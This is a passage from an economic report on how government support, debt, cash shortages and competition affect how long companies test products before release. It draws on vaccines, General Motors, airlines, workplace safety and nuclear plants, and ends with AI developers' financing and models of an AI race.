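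Rees and Neil Gunningham argued that self-regulation lasts only while companies fear stricter government rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis reported in 2026 that the NRC had approved cutting resources for safety inspections by about 38%. According to Camacho, the NRC's chairman has justified fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, yet only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later.

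### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In February 1976 an army recruit in New Jersey died from a strain of influenza that scientists linked to the pandemic of 1918. President Gerald Ford announced in March that the government would offer a vaccine to every American. Insurers then told the manufacturers that they would not cover claims that the vaccine had caused harm. The insurers had no evidence of a particular defect, but with so many people receiving the vaccine, even unfounded lawsuits could be very expensive to defend.

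The government first offered to take responsibility only for failures in its own duties. By July the manufacturers' lawyers were nearly satisfied with this wording, but the insurers still found the protection inadequate. The manufacturers would not supply the vaccine without insurance, so Congress passed a new law in August. As the court explained in *Gaul v. United States* (1984), the law relieved the companies of liability and made the federal government liable in their place. The government could still try to recover its costs from negligent manufacturers.

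Vaccination began on 1 October. By the time the government stopped it on 16 December, about 45 million people had received the vaccine, according to the historian Christopher Klein. Doctors had found an increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and researchers later put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations. The pandemic never came. People who believed the vaccine had injured them filed about 4,000 claims, and the government eventually paid out roughly $90 million. More than four years after the programme ended, GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981) was still examining how quickly officials dealt with the claims.

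The indemnity probably did not cause the harm. Researchers had tested the vaccine on about 5,000 people. At a rate of one extra case per 100,000, a trial of that size had a 5% chance of revealing even one, and tripling its size would have raised the chance to only about 14%. Only monitoring after release could detect a side effect this rare.

However, the law changed who had reason to act on the results of that monitoring. The government, which controlled the programme, now faced most of the claims instead of the manufacturers. It stopped the programme after 11 weeks and stored some of the remaining vaccine. According to the introduction to *The Swine Flu Affair*, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's study of the programme, the next administration had to decide in February 1977 whether to release that vaccine. An indemnity would be more dangerous if the company controlled the release while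 the state paid for the injuries.

### Operation Warp Speed

A vaccine maker normally waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production, because a failed trial would make the doses worthless. In 2020 the US government paid to remove this delay. It announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May, aiming to have the first of 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine available by January 2021. Two of its leaders, Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August that the government would back several vaccines based on four technologies, so that the programme could survive if some failed, and that production would start while the trials were still running.

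Moderna received up to $955 million for development, about half of it to expand its final trial to 30,000 people. In August the government also agreed to pay up to $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer, which developed its vaccine with the German company BioNTech, took no American money for research. In July the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine, so Pfizer bore the risk of failure itself.

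The earlier model of testing shows why this arrangement could lengthen the trials. Suppose production takes six months. If it begins only after testing, each month of testing delays supply by a month. The owners in the starting case stop testing after 4.6 months, so the first doses arrive in month 10.6. If the state pays for production to begin immediately, no doses will be ready before month six, so testing until then delays nothing. The owners then test for six months instead of 4.6, which lowers the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%, and the doses still arrive 4.6 months earlier.

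Moderna and Pfizer both began their final trials on 27 July. Moderna enrolled 30,420 people and Pfizer 43,548, with half receiving the vaccine and half a placebo. Russia, by contrast, approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August after trials with 76 people, before the large trial had begun.

On 6 October the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on how much evidence would be enough. It asked for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the participants had to be followed for two months or more. FDA officials explained that most serious side effects of vaccines appear within six weeks. Since the trials had started in late July and required two doses several weeks apart, neither company could meet the requirement before the presidential election on 3 November.

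President Donald Trump had repeatedly suggested that a vaccine might be ready by then. In September he said the planned standard sounded political and that the White House might reject it. The guidance remained with the White House for about two weeks. The FDA then published the two-month requirement in briefing papers for its outside advisers, and the White House cleared the guidance the same day. Trump called the guidance a "political hit job".

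The vaccine makers had also made it harder for themselves to rush. On 8 September the heads of nine companies promised to apply for authorisation only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Pfizer's chief executive had spoken of a result by the end of October, but on 16 October he said that the company would not have enough safety data to apply until late November. After discussions with the FDA, Pfizer also dropped its plan to examine the results after the first 32 infections, and by the time it looked at them there had been 94. On 9 November it announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. The final analysis put the figure at 95%, with eight cases of Covid-19 among vaccinated participants and 162 in the placebo group.

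The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. According to press reports, the White House chief of staff had told the FDA's commissioner to authorise Pfizer's by the end of that day or resign. The commissioner denied this. The trial was already complete and the agency's advisers had voted in favour, so any such pressure could have sped up the authorisation by about a day at most.

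Under a 2005 law, the government had already protected makers of Covid-19 vaccines from almost all injury claims, except in cases of wilful misconduct, so fear of lawsuits was not the reason for trials of this size and length. The cap on ℓ was even tighter than the one for nuclear operators. But the companies still had their reputations to protect, and the FDA required full trials, which government money made cheaper to run. Without the FDA's standard, a company with a guaranteed buyer and little liability would have had much less reason to wait before releasing its vaccine.

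The approach was expensive and did not remove every risk. The government promised AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion for a vaccine that the FDA never authorised. In early 2021 a contractor's plant contaminated material for up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, although quality checks caught the mistake before release. In April 2021 regulators paused use of that vaccine for ten days after six recipients developed a rare type of blood clot. Nearly seven million people had received it by then, so a trial with about 20,000 vaccinated participants would have been unlikely to find a single case.

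### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) failed to recall dangerous cars during the years when the state rescued it and owned part of it. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other models could slip out of position while the car was moving. This cut off the engine, made steering and braking harder, and prevented the airbags from inflating in a crash. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

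| Date | Ignition switch | Ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An engineer approves a switch that turns more easily than GM's specification allows | Private |
| 2005 | GM considers several repairs and rejects them | Private |
| 2006 | The same engineer approves a stronger switch for new cars but keeps the old part number | Private |
| 2007 | The federal safety regulator considers an investigation and decides against it | Private |
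| June–July 2009 | Cars with the original switch remain on the road | GM goes bankrupt; the US Treasury takes 60.8% of the new company |
| 2010 | The regulator again decides against an investigation | Treasury reduces its share to about a third |
| Spring 2012 | GM staff know that the switch can disable airbags | Part state-owned |
| April 2013 | Lawyers for a dead driver's family show that GM changed the part | Part state-owned |
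| 9 December 2013 | No recall yet | Treasury sells its last shares |
| 17 December 2013 | A GM committee postpones a decision on a recall | Private |
| 31 January 2014 | The committee decides on a recall | Private |

GM's recall came 53 days after the government sold its last shares, but the delays began before the rescue, which weakens the suggestion that the government wanted to protect its investment. GM's engineers had known since at least 2004 that some cars stalled, and the company rejected a repair four years before the rescue. One estimate put the extra cost of a better switch at about 90 cents per car. The regulator declined to investigate in 2007, when the government owned no shares, and again in 2010. GM's committee also postponed its decision on the recall after the government had sold its shares.

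Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that staff had treated stalling as a customer inconvenience because they did not understand that it also switched off the airbags. Departments failed to share what they knew, and the unchanged part number misled investigators for years. In a 2015 settlement with the Justice Department, GM admitted that it had failed to tell the regulator about the defect from 2012 to 2014 and paid $900 million. Neither Valukas nor the Justice Department attributed the delay to the rescue or to the Treasury's shares.

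The bankruptcy may have created a different incentive, to keep a defect quiet until the court approved the sale of the old company's assets. The new GM bought those assets free of most earlier legal claims, although it accepted responsibility for later accidents in old cars. It then tried to use this protection against owners who sued over the switch. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed many of those claims to proceed because GM had not told the owners about the defect before the bankruptcy. Nothing in the two investigations shows that GM's managers kept the defect quiet for this reason, and most of the delay has simpler explanations. One company without a comparable control group is not enough evidence to rule out a smaller effect of state ownership.

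### When support protects testing

State support is most likely to protect testing when it reduces what a company loses by delaying release, but not what it loses if the product fails. Pfizer's contract came close to this. The order would still have stood after another month of trials, but the company would have earned nothing from it if the vaccine had failed. A contract with a bonus for delivery before the election would have had the opposite effect, even with the same total payment, because delay would have cost the company more.

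A government that pays for a product may also want it released early, as the White House did with Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. Someone else then has to decide whether the product has passed. The FDA could do this because it had published a standard before the results were known, and the companies had publicly committed to a similar one.

A government that caps liability needs to replace the deterrent the cap removes. Nuclear operators have to buy insurance and accept inspections, and those with poor records pay higher premiums. The same requirements would matter for proposals to limit AI developers' liability, since a cap alone would only reduce what the owners stand to lose.

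## Capital intensity, debt and the cost of delay

A company's finances affect how long it can afford to test, even if the state offers neither a rescue nor a liability cap. "Expensive" can mean several things in the common claim that expensive products create pressure to release early.

Capital intensity is how much a company must invest in plant and equipment for each unit of revenue. A sunk cost is money that the company has spent and cannot get back. Debt is what the company owes to lenders. Economists usually measure it as leverage, the ratio of debt to total assets. A company is short of cash when it struggles to pay its bills on time, whatever its assets are worth.

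Capital intensity, heavy debt and a shortage of cash often occur separately. A company that builds a $10 billion factory from past profits is capital-intensive but has no debt. A software company that borrowed heavily to buy a competitor has large debts and hardly any equipment. Either may have plenty of cash or almost none.

A sunk cost gives no financial reason to hurry. The $10 billion is gone whether the product comes out in March or June. But managers who feel they must justify the expense may hurry anyway.

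### How finances change the testing decision

Equipment that stands idle until release raises the cost of delay, d. Suppose the company in the earlier example owns $30 billion of computer chips that lose their value evenly over five years. Leaving them all idle wastes $0.5 billion a month. Adding that to the original $0.2 billion cuts the owners' best testing time from 4.6 months to 2.1. If only a fifth of the chips are idle, the best time is 3.8 months, and if all of them are in use for other work, it stays at 4.6. The price of the equipment therefore matters less than whether the company can use it for something else.

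Debt can make owners gamble when a company is close to insolvency. Suppose a company owes $10 billion and will be worth $9 billion if it finishes testing. The lenders have first claim, so the owners will get nothing. If the company releases immediately, there is a 50% chance that it will be worth $13 billion and a 50% chance that an accident will leave it worth only $3 billion. Early release therefore reduces the company's average value by $1 billion, to $8 billion. But it gives the owners a 50% chance of getting $3 billion and nothing more to lose, while the lenders' average payment falls from $9 billion to $6.5 billion. Without the debt, the owners would finish testing. Becker and Strömberg describe this conflict between shareholders and lenders in distressed firms, and add that the shareholders may also prefer to invest little.

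A shortage of cash can reduce testing even if the owners do not want to gamble. Safety measures cost money now and pay off slowly, by preventing accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that a company short of cash may therefore reject safety measures that would save it money in the long run. The benefits are also hard to demonstrate to investors, because serious accidents are rare.

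Large assets and reserves have the opposite effect. They raise ℓ, as franchise value does, and let the company survive a long delay without new funding. The same factory may therefore lead a company to hurry before release but be cautious afterwards, when an accident could close the factory.

### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines provide some of the oldest evidence, because they have to report accidents and publish their accounts. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and taxes. She used the previous year's margin because an accident itself reduces profits. She also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan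 operations, and conditions that affected every airline in a given year.

An operating margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate met only a lenient standard of statistical significance. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that bad managers caused both the losses and the accidents.

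The link was strongest among smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among large ones. She also examined incidents, which are hazardous events without serious injury or damage, in separate data from 1981 to 1986. An extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. These figures are less reliable than the accident counts because airlines can partly choose which incidents to report. Rose suggests that large airlines may differ from small ones because they can raise money more easily or because the Federal Aviation Administration watches them more closely.

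Peter Madsen later found a more complicated relationship. In his study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, each 10% deviation from the profit target went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. An airline just short of its target may economise on safety to reach it, whereas one far below cannot reach it that way. If so, managers may cut corners to meet a target even when the company has enough cash.

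Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study of airlines by Georges Dionne and colleagues, who found that leverage had some effect on accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Owners of such airlines have a reason to gamble, but the airlines are probably also short of cash, and accident records alone are not enough to determine which explains the effect.

*How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) measured airlines' service quality by lost baggage and late arrivals. Quality fell when airlines were in financial distress but was higher once they entered bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law lets a company suspend most payments to its existing lenders while it reorganises, so the improvement is consistent with the idea that payments falling due cause much of the decline in quality. However, lost baggage is a poor guide to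 crashes, and an airline may protect its maintenance budget long after it has cut its ground staff.

### Debt, recalls and empty shelves

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or a higher likelihood of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. This evidence bears more directly on product testing, because a recall usually means that a company sold something unsafe.

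Debt and recalls could both result from bad management, so Kini and colleagues also studied two outside events that reduced the cash flow of whole industries. In a further comparison, they used the 2008 financial crisis, when companies suddenly struggled to replace loans that were falling due. Companies with more debt due at the start of the crisis later had more recalls. They had agreed to the repayment dates before the crisis, so the dates were unlikely to reflect the quality of products sold during it.

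Recalls are an imperfect measure of defects. General Motors left a dangerous switch in its cars for years before announcing a recall, and an indebted company may have more reason to postpone one. With such delays, recall data would miss some unsafe products and understate the effect of debt.

How strictly lenders enforce repayment also seems to matter. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures* compares China and the United States under strict and weak enforcement. Debt is associated with more product failures where lenders can enforce it strictly and fewer where they cannot. A company that can postpone repayment without much penalty may be able to keep spending on quality. This resembles a soft budget constraint, although here lenders bear the cost and may charge more for the next loan.

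A study of supermarkets shows the trade-off where accidents play no part. *Running on Empty?* (Matsa, 2011) used the price surveys behind the US consumer price index to measure how often products were out of stock. Supermarkets that took on heavy debt had more shortages. They appeared to be saving cash for their lenders, even though empty shelves lost them sales and could drive customers away.

### Workplace injuries when cash arrives or runs out

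Workplace injuries are more common than air crashes or recalls, so they provide much larger samples. Cohn and Wardlaw combined US government injury records with company accounts for 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 firms. They compared each workplace with itself in other years and allowed for changes that affected its whole industry or state.

When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by about 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), its injury rate the following year was 5.6% higher, which would raise the average from about 4.1 injuries per 100 workers to roughly 4.4. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. In industries that relied more heavily on physical equipment, the increase in all injuries was 7.7%, so debt appears to matter more in capital-intensive businesses. Future debt did not predict current injuries, which makes it less likely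 that injuries caused the borrowing.

Firms still partly choose how much debt they carry, so Cohn and Wardlaw examined three events that changed how much cash some firms had for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 tax law let companies bring foreign profits home at 5.25% instead of 35%. In the credit crisis of 2007 and 2008, firms with loans falling due had to find cash to repay them. Changes in the oil price affected oil companies' income and therefore the money available to their other businesses, such as chemical plants.

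| Event | Workplaces affected | Injury rate after a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Owned by firms with foreign profits | 8.7% lower with more cash |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Owned by firms with much debt due within a year | 11.9% higher with less cash |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Non-oil sites owned by oil producers | 8.4% lower with more cash |

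The three estimates agree in direction, but each has a weakness. The workplaces in the credit-crisis comparison differed from the control group beforehand, and injuries in the two groups had not followed parallel trends. The oil comparison uses 150 workplaces from only 19 firms. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces within the same industry, the effect of the tax holiday was statistically significant in only one of their two models. They also had to estimate how much cash each firm gained or lost. Any other single cause of all three results would have to coincide with three unrelated events, so a shortage of cash remains the most likely explanation.

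Randall Filer and Devra Golbe, by contrast, found in 2003 that firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the sample was small and that a company can save money in ways that injure workers without breaking a rule. An AI developer under financial pressure could similarly run every test that its safety framework requires but give its staff less time to investigate odd results.

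Profitable companies can neglect safety too, because they may still give their plants tight budgets. In 2005, when BP was highly profitable, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

In mining, researchers can separate the effect of having cash from the effect of losing revenue while work stops. When the price of a metal rises, a mine earns more and can afford better safety measures, but each hour it spends on safety instead of production also costs more. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, used changes in world prices to study metal mines in the United States. Higher prices substantially increased both injuries and violations of safety rules, while events that only gave mines more cash reduced injuries. This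 means that in a boom, the incentive to produce more outweighed the benefit of being able to afford safety.

Market discipline can make banks safer, but lenders who intervene in other companies may make those companies less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) examines companies that broke their loan conditions, which gives lenders more influence over how a company operates. Workplace safety declined after lenders intervened, apparently because they pushed for lower costs. Lenders want their loans repaid and have little reason to support a safety measure that costs the company more than the injury it would prevent.

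### Why profit-seeking owners did not make reactors less safe

Starting in the late 1990s, as American states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used several measures of safety to compare changes at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. She found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors produced more electricity.

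Before the sale, a regulated utility could charge its customers prices that covered its approved costs, so a shutdown did not necessarily reduce its profits much. After the sale, an independent producer sold the electricity at the market price and earned nothing while the reactor was off. At an illustrative price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $1.2 million of revenue each day it is shut down. Fuel is a small part of its costs, so the owner saves little by not running it. Managers therefore have a strong reason to prevent faults that would force a shutdown, as Hausman explained in an article for a general audience.

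The owner of an expensive asset has a reason to hurry before it starts operating. A company with a finished but unlicensed reactor, for example, loses money every month. Once the asset is operating, the owner has a reason to be careful, because an accident would stop it earning. Most of the reactors in Hausman's study were already running, so they show only this second effect. The study provides little evidence about how a profit-seeking owner would treat the final tests on a new plant.

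The improvement is uncertain. An earlier version of the research, presented at a talk advertised by Bay Area Science (2012), claimed only that safety "did not deteriorate" and in some cases improved. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) re-examines the research on emergency shutdowns and corrects several problems in its data and methods. After these corrections, the estimated benefit is much smaller, and it loses statistical significance when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Emergency shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of safety, because an owner who wants to avoid lost revenue could reduce them by maintaining the plant better or by keeping it running when it should stop. There is stronger support for the conclusion that safety did not noticeably worsen.

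Other industries went through similar changes without widespread harm. A review of American aviation and railways and British nuclear power after deregulation found no general decline in safety, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the long-term record improved in aviation and rail. The researchers warned that rapid change could be dangerous, especially when a company replaced its managers, cut staff or reorganised. A safety regulator continued to set standards in all of these industries, so the results do not show what profit-seeking owners would do without one.

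### How frontier AI developers pay for computing power

Training and running AI models requires large numbers of specialised chips, which makes frontier AI far more capital-intensive than most software. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can cover much of the cost with their profits from advertising, software and cloud computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew by spending more than they earned and raising the difference from investors. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI's funding now also depends on a rocket and satellite business.

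Even the richest companies use outside money to build data centres. In October 2025 Meta put its Hyperion site in Louisiana into a $27 billion joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture, while Meta owns the rest and rents the buildings. Meta can leave after four years, but it has promised to compensate the investors, up to a limit, if the site has lost value by then. Press reports that month also described a $20 billion plan in which a separate company would buy Nvidia chips, mostly with borrowed money, and rent them to xAI.

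Lenders to an AI developer's suppliers can be indirectly exposed to the developer. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, the same month the press reported that it had a contract to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion of computing power over five years. By December the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had reached its highest level since 2009. Investors worried about how much Oracle would have to borrow for its data centres and whether OpenAI, its largest customer, could pay.

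Chip makers also finance their own customers, in what critics call circular deals:

- In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. The letter was not binding, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to a smaller investment of $30 billion.
- In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depended partly on OpenAI's purchases of AMD chips.
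- In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $5 billion and $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

Part of the investor's money in such a deal comes back to it, or to a partner, as sales. This can be sound, since manufacturers in many industries lend to their customers. But if demand for AI fell, a chip maker would lose sales and its stake in the developer would lose value, making it harder for the chip maker to help when the developer most needed money.

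These contracts reward installing chips, not releasing a model early. They can still add to the pressure to release, because a developer that installs more chips needs more revenue to pay for them.

### Which pressures apply to which developers

Idle equipment probably puts less pressure on AI developers than on companies that build a plant for a single product. While a finished model goes through its final tests, the developer can use the same chips to run older models or train the next one. Delay costs the developer the extra revenue the new model would have earned. The pressure would be stronger on a company that had built more capacity than its existing products could use, which could happen to Alphabet or Meta as easily as to OpenAI.

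Developers that rely on investors are more exposed to a shortage of cash. Suppose one has $12 billion in the bank and spends $1.5 billion a month more than it earns. It would need new money in eight months. Two more months of testing would cost it $3 billion and, if investors are waiting to see the new model before they commit, leave it only six months to persuade them. Fixed payments for computing power do not add to the cost of delay, but they reduce how long the company can delay before it risks bankruptcy.

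A developer probably has little incentive to gamble on safety while it is worth far more than it owes. OpenAI and Anthropic raised most of their early funding by selling shares, so their owners would have a lot to lose from a serious accident. That could change quickly if investors lost confidence, because the company's value would fall while its long contracts for computing power remained, and those contracts would then act much like debt. A federal guarantee for data-centre loans would reduce interest payments but give lenders less reason to watch for this change.

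Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are in the best position to delay a release, because they have other income and an accident could damage businesses worth much more than their AI products. Their wealth does not ensure that they will wait, since an AI division inside a rich company may have its own budget and deadlines, as divisions at BP did. Large airlines in Rose's study were also not consistently safer when they earned more.

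The mining results suggest that a boom may not give AI developers more time to test. Rising demand for AI brings in money, but it also increases what a company loses by holding a model back. In metal mines, the second effect was stronger. Unlike a mine, an AI developer can add computing power for testing without stopping its other work, so it may find it easier to spend extra cash on safety.

A public offering could have mixed effects too. Press reports in late 2025 said that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for possible offerings. Selling shares would bring in cash and reduce the risk of running out before a model was ready, but it would also expose a developer to quarterly expectations. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that workplace injuries were higher at companies that met or only just beat analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that managers had cut back on safety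 to meet them. In the United States, a company that offers shares must also tell investors its main risks, and it can face lawsuits if the description is misleading. Developers would have to put in writing how an accident or a delayed release could affect their business.

No study has yet linked AI developers' finances to how long they test their models. Researchers would need to know when testing began and ended for each model, how much cash the developer had at the time and when it expected to raise more. Even with those records, they would have only a handful of companies to compare. A funding round often happens around the same time as a new model and a competitor's release, so it would be hard to tell which of them had changed the testing timetable.

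## Competition to be first

A rival can shorten or lengthen testing, depending on what the companies compete for. In a race for a prize, whoever finishes first gains something the others can't get later, such as a patent, credit for a discovery or customers who rarely switch. Suppose the prize is worth $10 billion to the owners in the earlier example, and each month of testing lowers their chance of winning it by two percentage points. Waiting then costs them an extra $0.2 billion a month. This doubles the cost of delay, d, and cuts testing from 4.6 months to 3.2.

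Price competition needs no deadline. It shortens testing by eroding franchise value, which leaves the owners with less to lose from an accident.

Companies may also compete on their reputation for safety. If an accident would drive away a further $20 billion of business, the owners' loss ℓ rises from $20 billion to $40 billion and they test for 6.0 months. This pressure depends on having rivals that customers can switch to. The same rival can encourage both haste and caution. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus, but it also stood to lose orders to Airbus if the aircraft proved unsafe.

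### Rushed work in structural biology

Some of the best evidence on racing comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. *Race to the Bottom*, by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, studies this competition using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit their structures. The archive contains standard measures of quality, including how finely the experiment resolved the protein and how well the proposed structure fits the data. Most fields have no comparable measures, so researchers have to judge quality by citations, which also reflect how fashionable a subject is.

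Hill and Stein used what scientists already knew about each protein to estimate how promising a project was. More promising projects attracted more competing teams. These teams deposited their structures sooner after collecting the data, and the structures were of lower quality.

Work on promising proteins might be worse simply because those proteins are harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that were assigned to cover many proteins and had less to gain from publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have dropped as sharply with a protein's potential in these groups as it did elsewhere. The drop was smaller, which points to racing as a cause. The groups may have differed from university laboratories in other ways, but this is still unusually direct evidence, because Hill and Stein measured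 the quality of the finished work.

How hard competitors race also depends on how much they think they would lose by being beaten. In a companion paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received about 20% fewer citations than the winners, or about 45% of the combined total. The structural biologists they surveyed expected a larger penalty. Companies may similarly rush more than the prize justifies if they overestimate the advantage of being first.

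The effect could be weaker for a dangerous product, because the company that makes it could face lawsuits or collapse. Scientists who publish a poor protein structure may waste other researchers' time, but they do not face those risks.

### Thinner margins and riskier banks

In banking, competition reduced profits without creating a race. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) examined large American banks after states relaxed the rules that had protected them from competitors. He judged a bank's market power by comparing the market value of its assets with their book value. Banks with more market power held more capital. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. Keeley argued that stronger competition had reduced banks' franchise value and encouraged them to take more risk.

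Well-run banks might be both profitable and safe, in which case market power would not be the cause of their safety. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin addressed this problem in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* by studying the removal of barriers to interstate banking. States admitted banks from different parts of the country at different times, and a bank was more likely to enter a market close to its home. The researchers used these dates and distances to estimate how much new competition each bank faced, including differences between banks in the same state. More competition made banks riskier. Their profits and franchise value fell, and they relaxed their lending standards.

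John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in 2005 that competition also lowers the interest borrowers pay, so they have less need to take risks and are more likely to repay. In the American reforms, the loss of profits seems to have outweighed this benefit.

A price war would matter to an AI developer mainly if it reduced expected future profits. A developer that loses money on every customer today still has a lot to lose if its investors expect large profits later.

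### Whether customers punish accidents

Evidence from airlines gives little support to the argument for market discipline, which is that an unsafe company will lose customers. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) studied serious accidents at US airlines between 1960 and 1985. An accident reduced the value of the airline's shares by about 1% on average, a loss much smaller than the total harm it caused. Passengers hardly reacted to accidents before the government deregulated fares and routes in 1978, and there was only weak evidence that they reacted more strongly afterwards.

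In a 1985 study of drug and car recalls, Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found that shareholders lost more than the direct cost of the recalls, as one would expect if the companies' reputations had suffered. But when George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the car recalls three years later, they found little sign of such losses.

Customers may also punish companies that did nothing wrong. In 2007 American authorities recalled many toys, mostly because they contained lead. Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman found that even manufacturers with no recalls had sales of infant and preschool toys that Christmas about 25% lower than in earlier years. Parents apparently found it hard to tell which toys were safe. American utilities had a similar experience after the Three Mile Island accident. Such spillovers make it less profitable to be the most careful company in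 an industry.

Concern for reputation is therefore most likely to make companies test for longer when customers can compare products before buying and can trace a failure to its maker. Even then, this concern does little to protect third parties.

### The first models of an AI race

Economists have modelled races for patents since the 1970s. Early models related the number of competitors to how much each spent on research. Later ones let companies watch each other's progress, so a company could overtake the leader or give up after falling too far behind. These models did not include a disaster that could harm every competitor.

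*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety work to do, on a scale from zero to one. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety work wins. The winner's level of safety work equals the probability that its AI is safe. An unsafe AI causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

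Suppose all skill levels are public and each team values only its own victory. If the leader's skill is 0.3 above the runner-up's, the leader can do at most 0.3 of safety work, because the runner-up could overtake it by doing none. The AI then has a 30% chance of being safe. If each team instead values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the same lead allows a 60% chance, because the runner-up is less willing to risk disaster to win.

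Adding teams tends to make the leader's margin smaller. The effect of information is less obvious. Suppose skill levels are spread evenly between zero and one, and the teams are fully hostile:

| Number of teams | Disaster probability if no team knows any skill level, including its own | Disaster probability if every team knows all skill levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

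In this model, information increases the danger. A team that knows nothing stops cutting safety when a further cut would endanger it more than it would improve its chance of winning, but a leader that knows the runner-up is close has to guard against the runner-up dropping all its safety work. Additional teams matter less when differences in skill are large compared with the speed gained by skipping safety.

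The model assumes that each team chooses once, so no team can slow down after seeing a rival do so. It also assumes that the first AI decides everything, leaving no reward for a better second product.

### What drives the speed in Gan's model

Many AI experts consider racing a serious danger. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over a five-year horizon. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5, and the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no additional measures. Assuming practical safeguards, they put five risks above 10%, and competitive dynamics was not one of them. These ratings are opinions, and they do not show how much of the danger comes from competition itself.

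Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two causes, the contest for commercial leadership and an externality. The externality is that a catastrophe would ruin every developer, but each considers only its own share of the added danger. The model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

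Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research stays at 5%, and customers use the rest. Faster research ends the period sooner, which leaves less time to accumulate safety knowledge and raises the probability of a catastrophe. A developer that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a prize worth half the industry's final value. If it finishes one year before both rivals, its chance is 55% instead of one in three.

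Slowing down makes sense to a developer only if another month reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. For a rule that sets the same research share for everyone, the hurdle is just the monthly discount rate r, which measures how much the developers lose by receiving their money a month later. For a racing developer it is:

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

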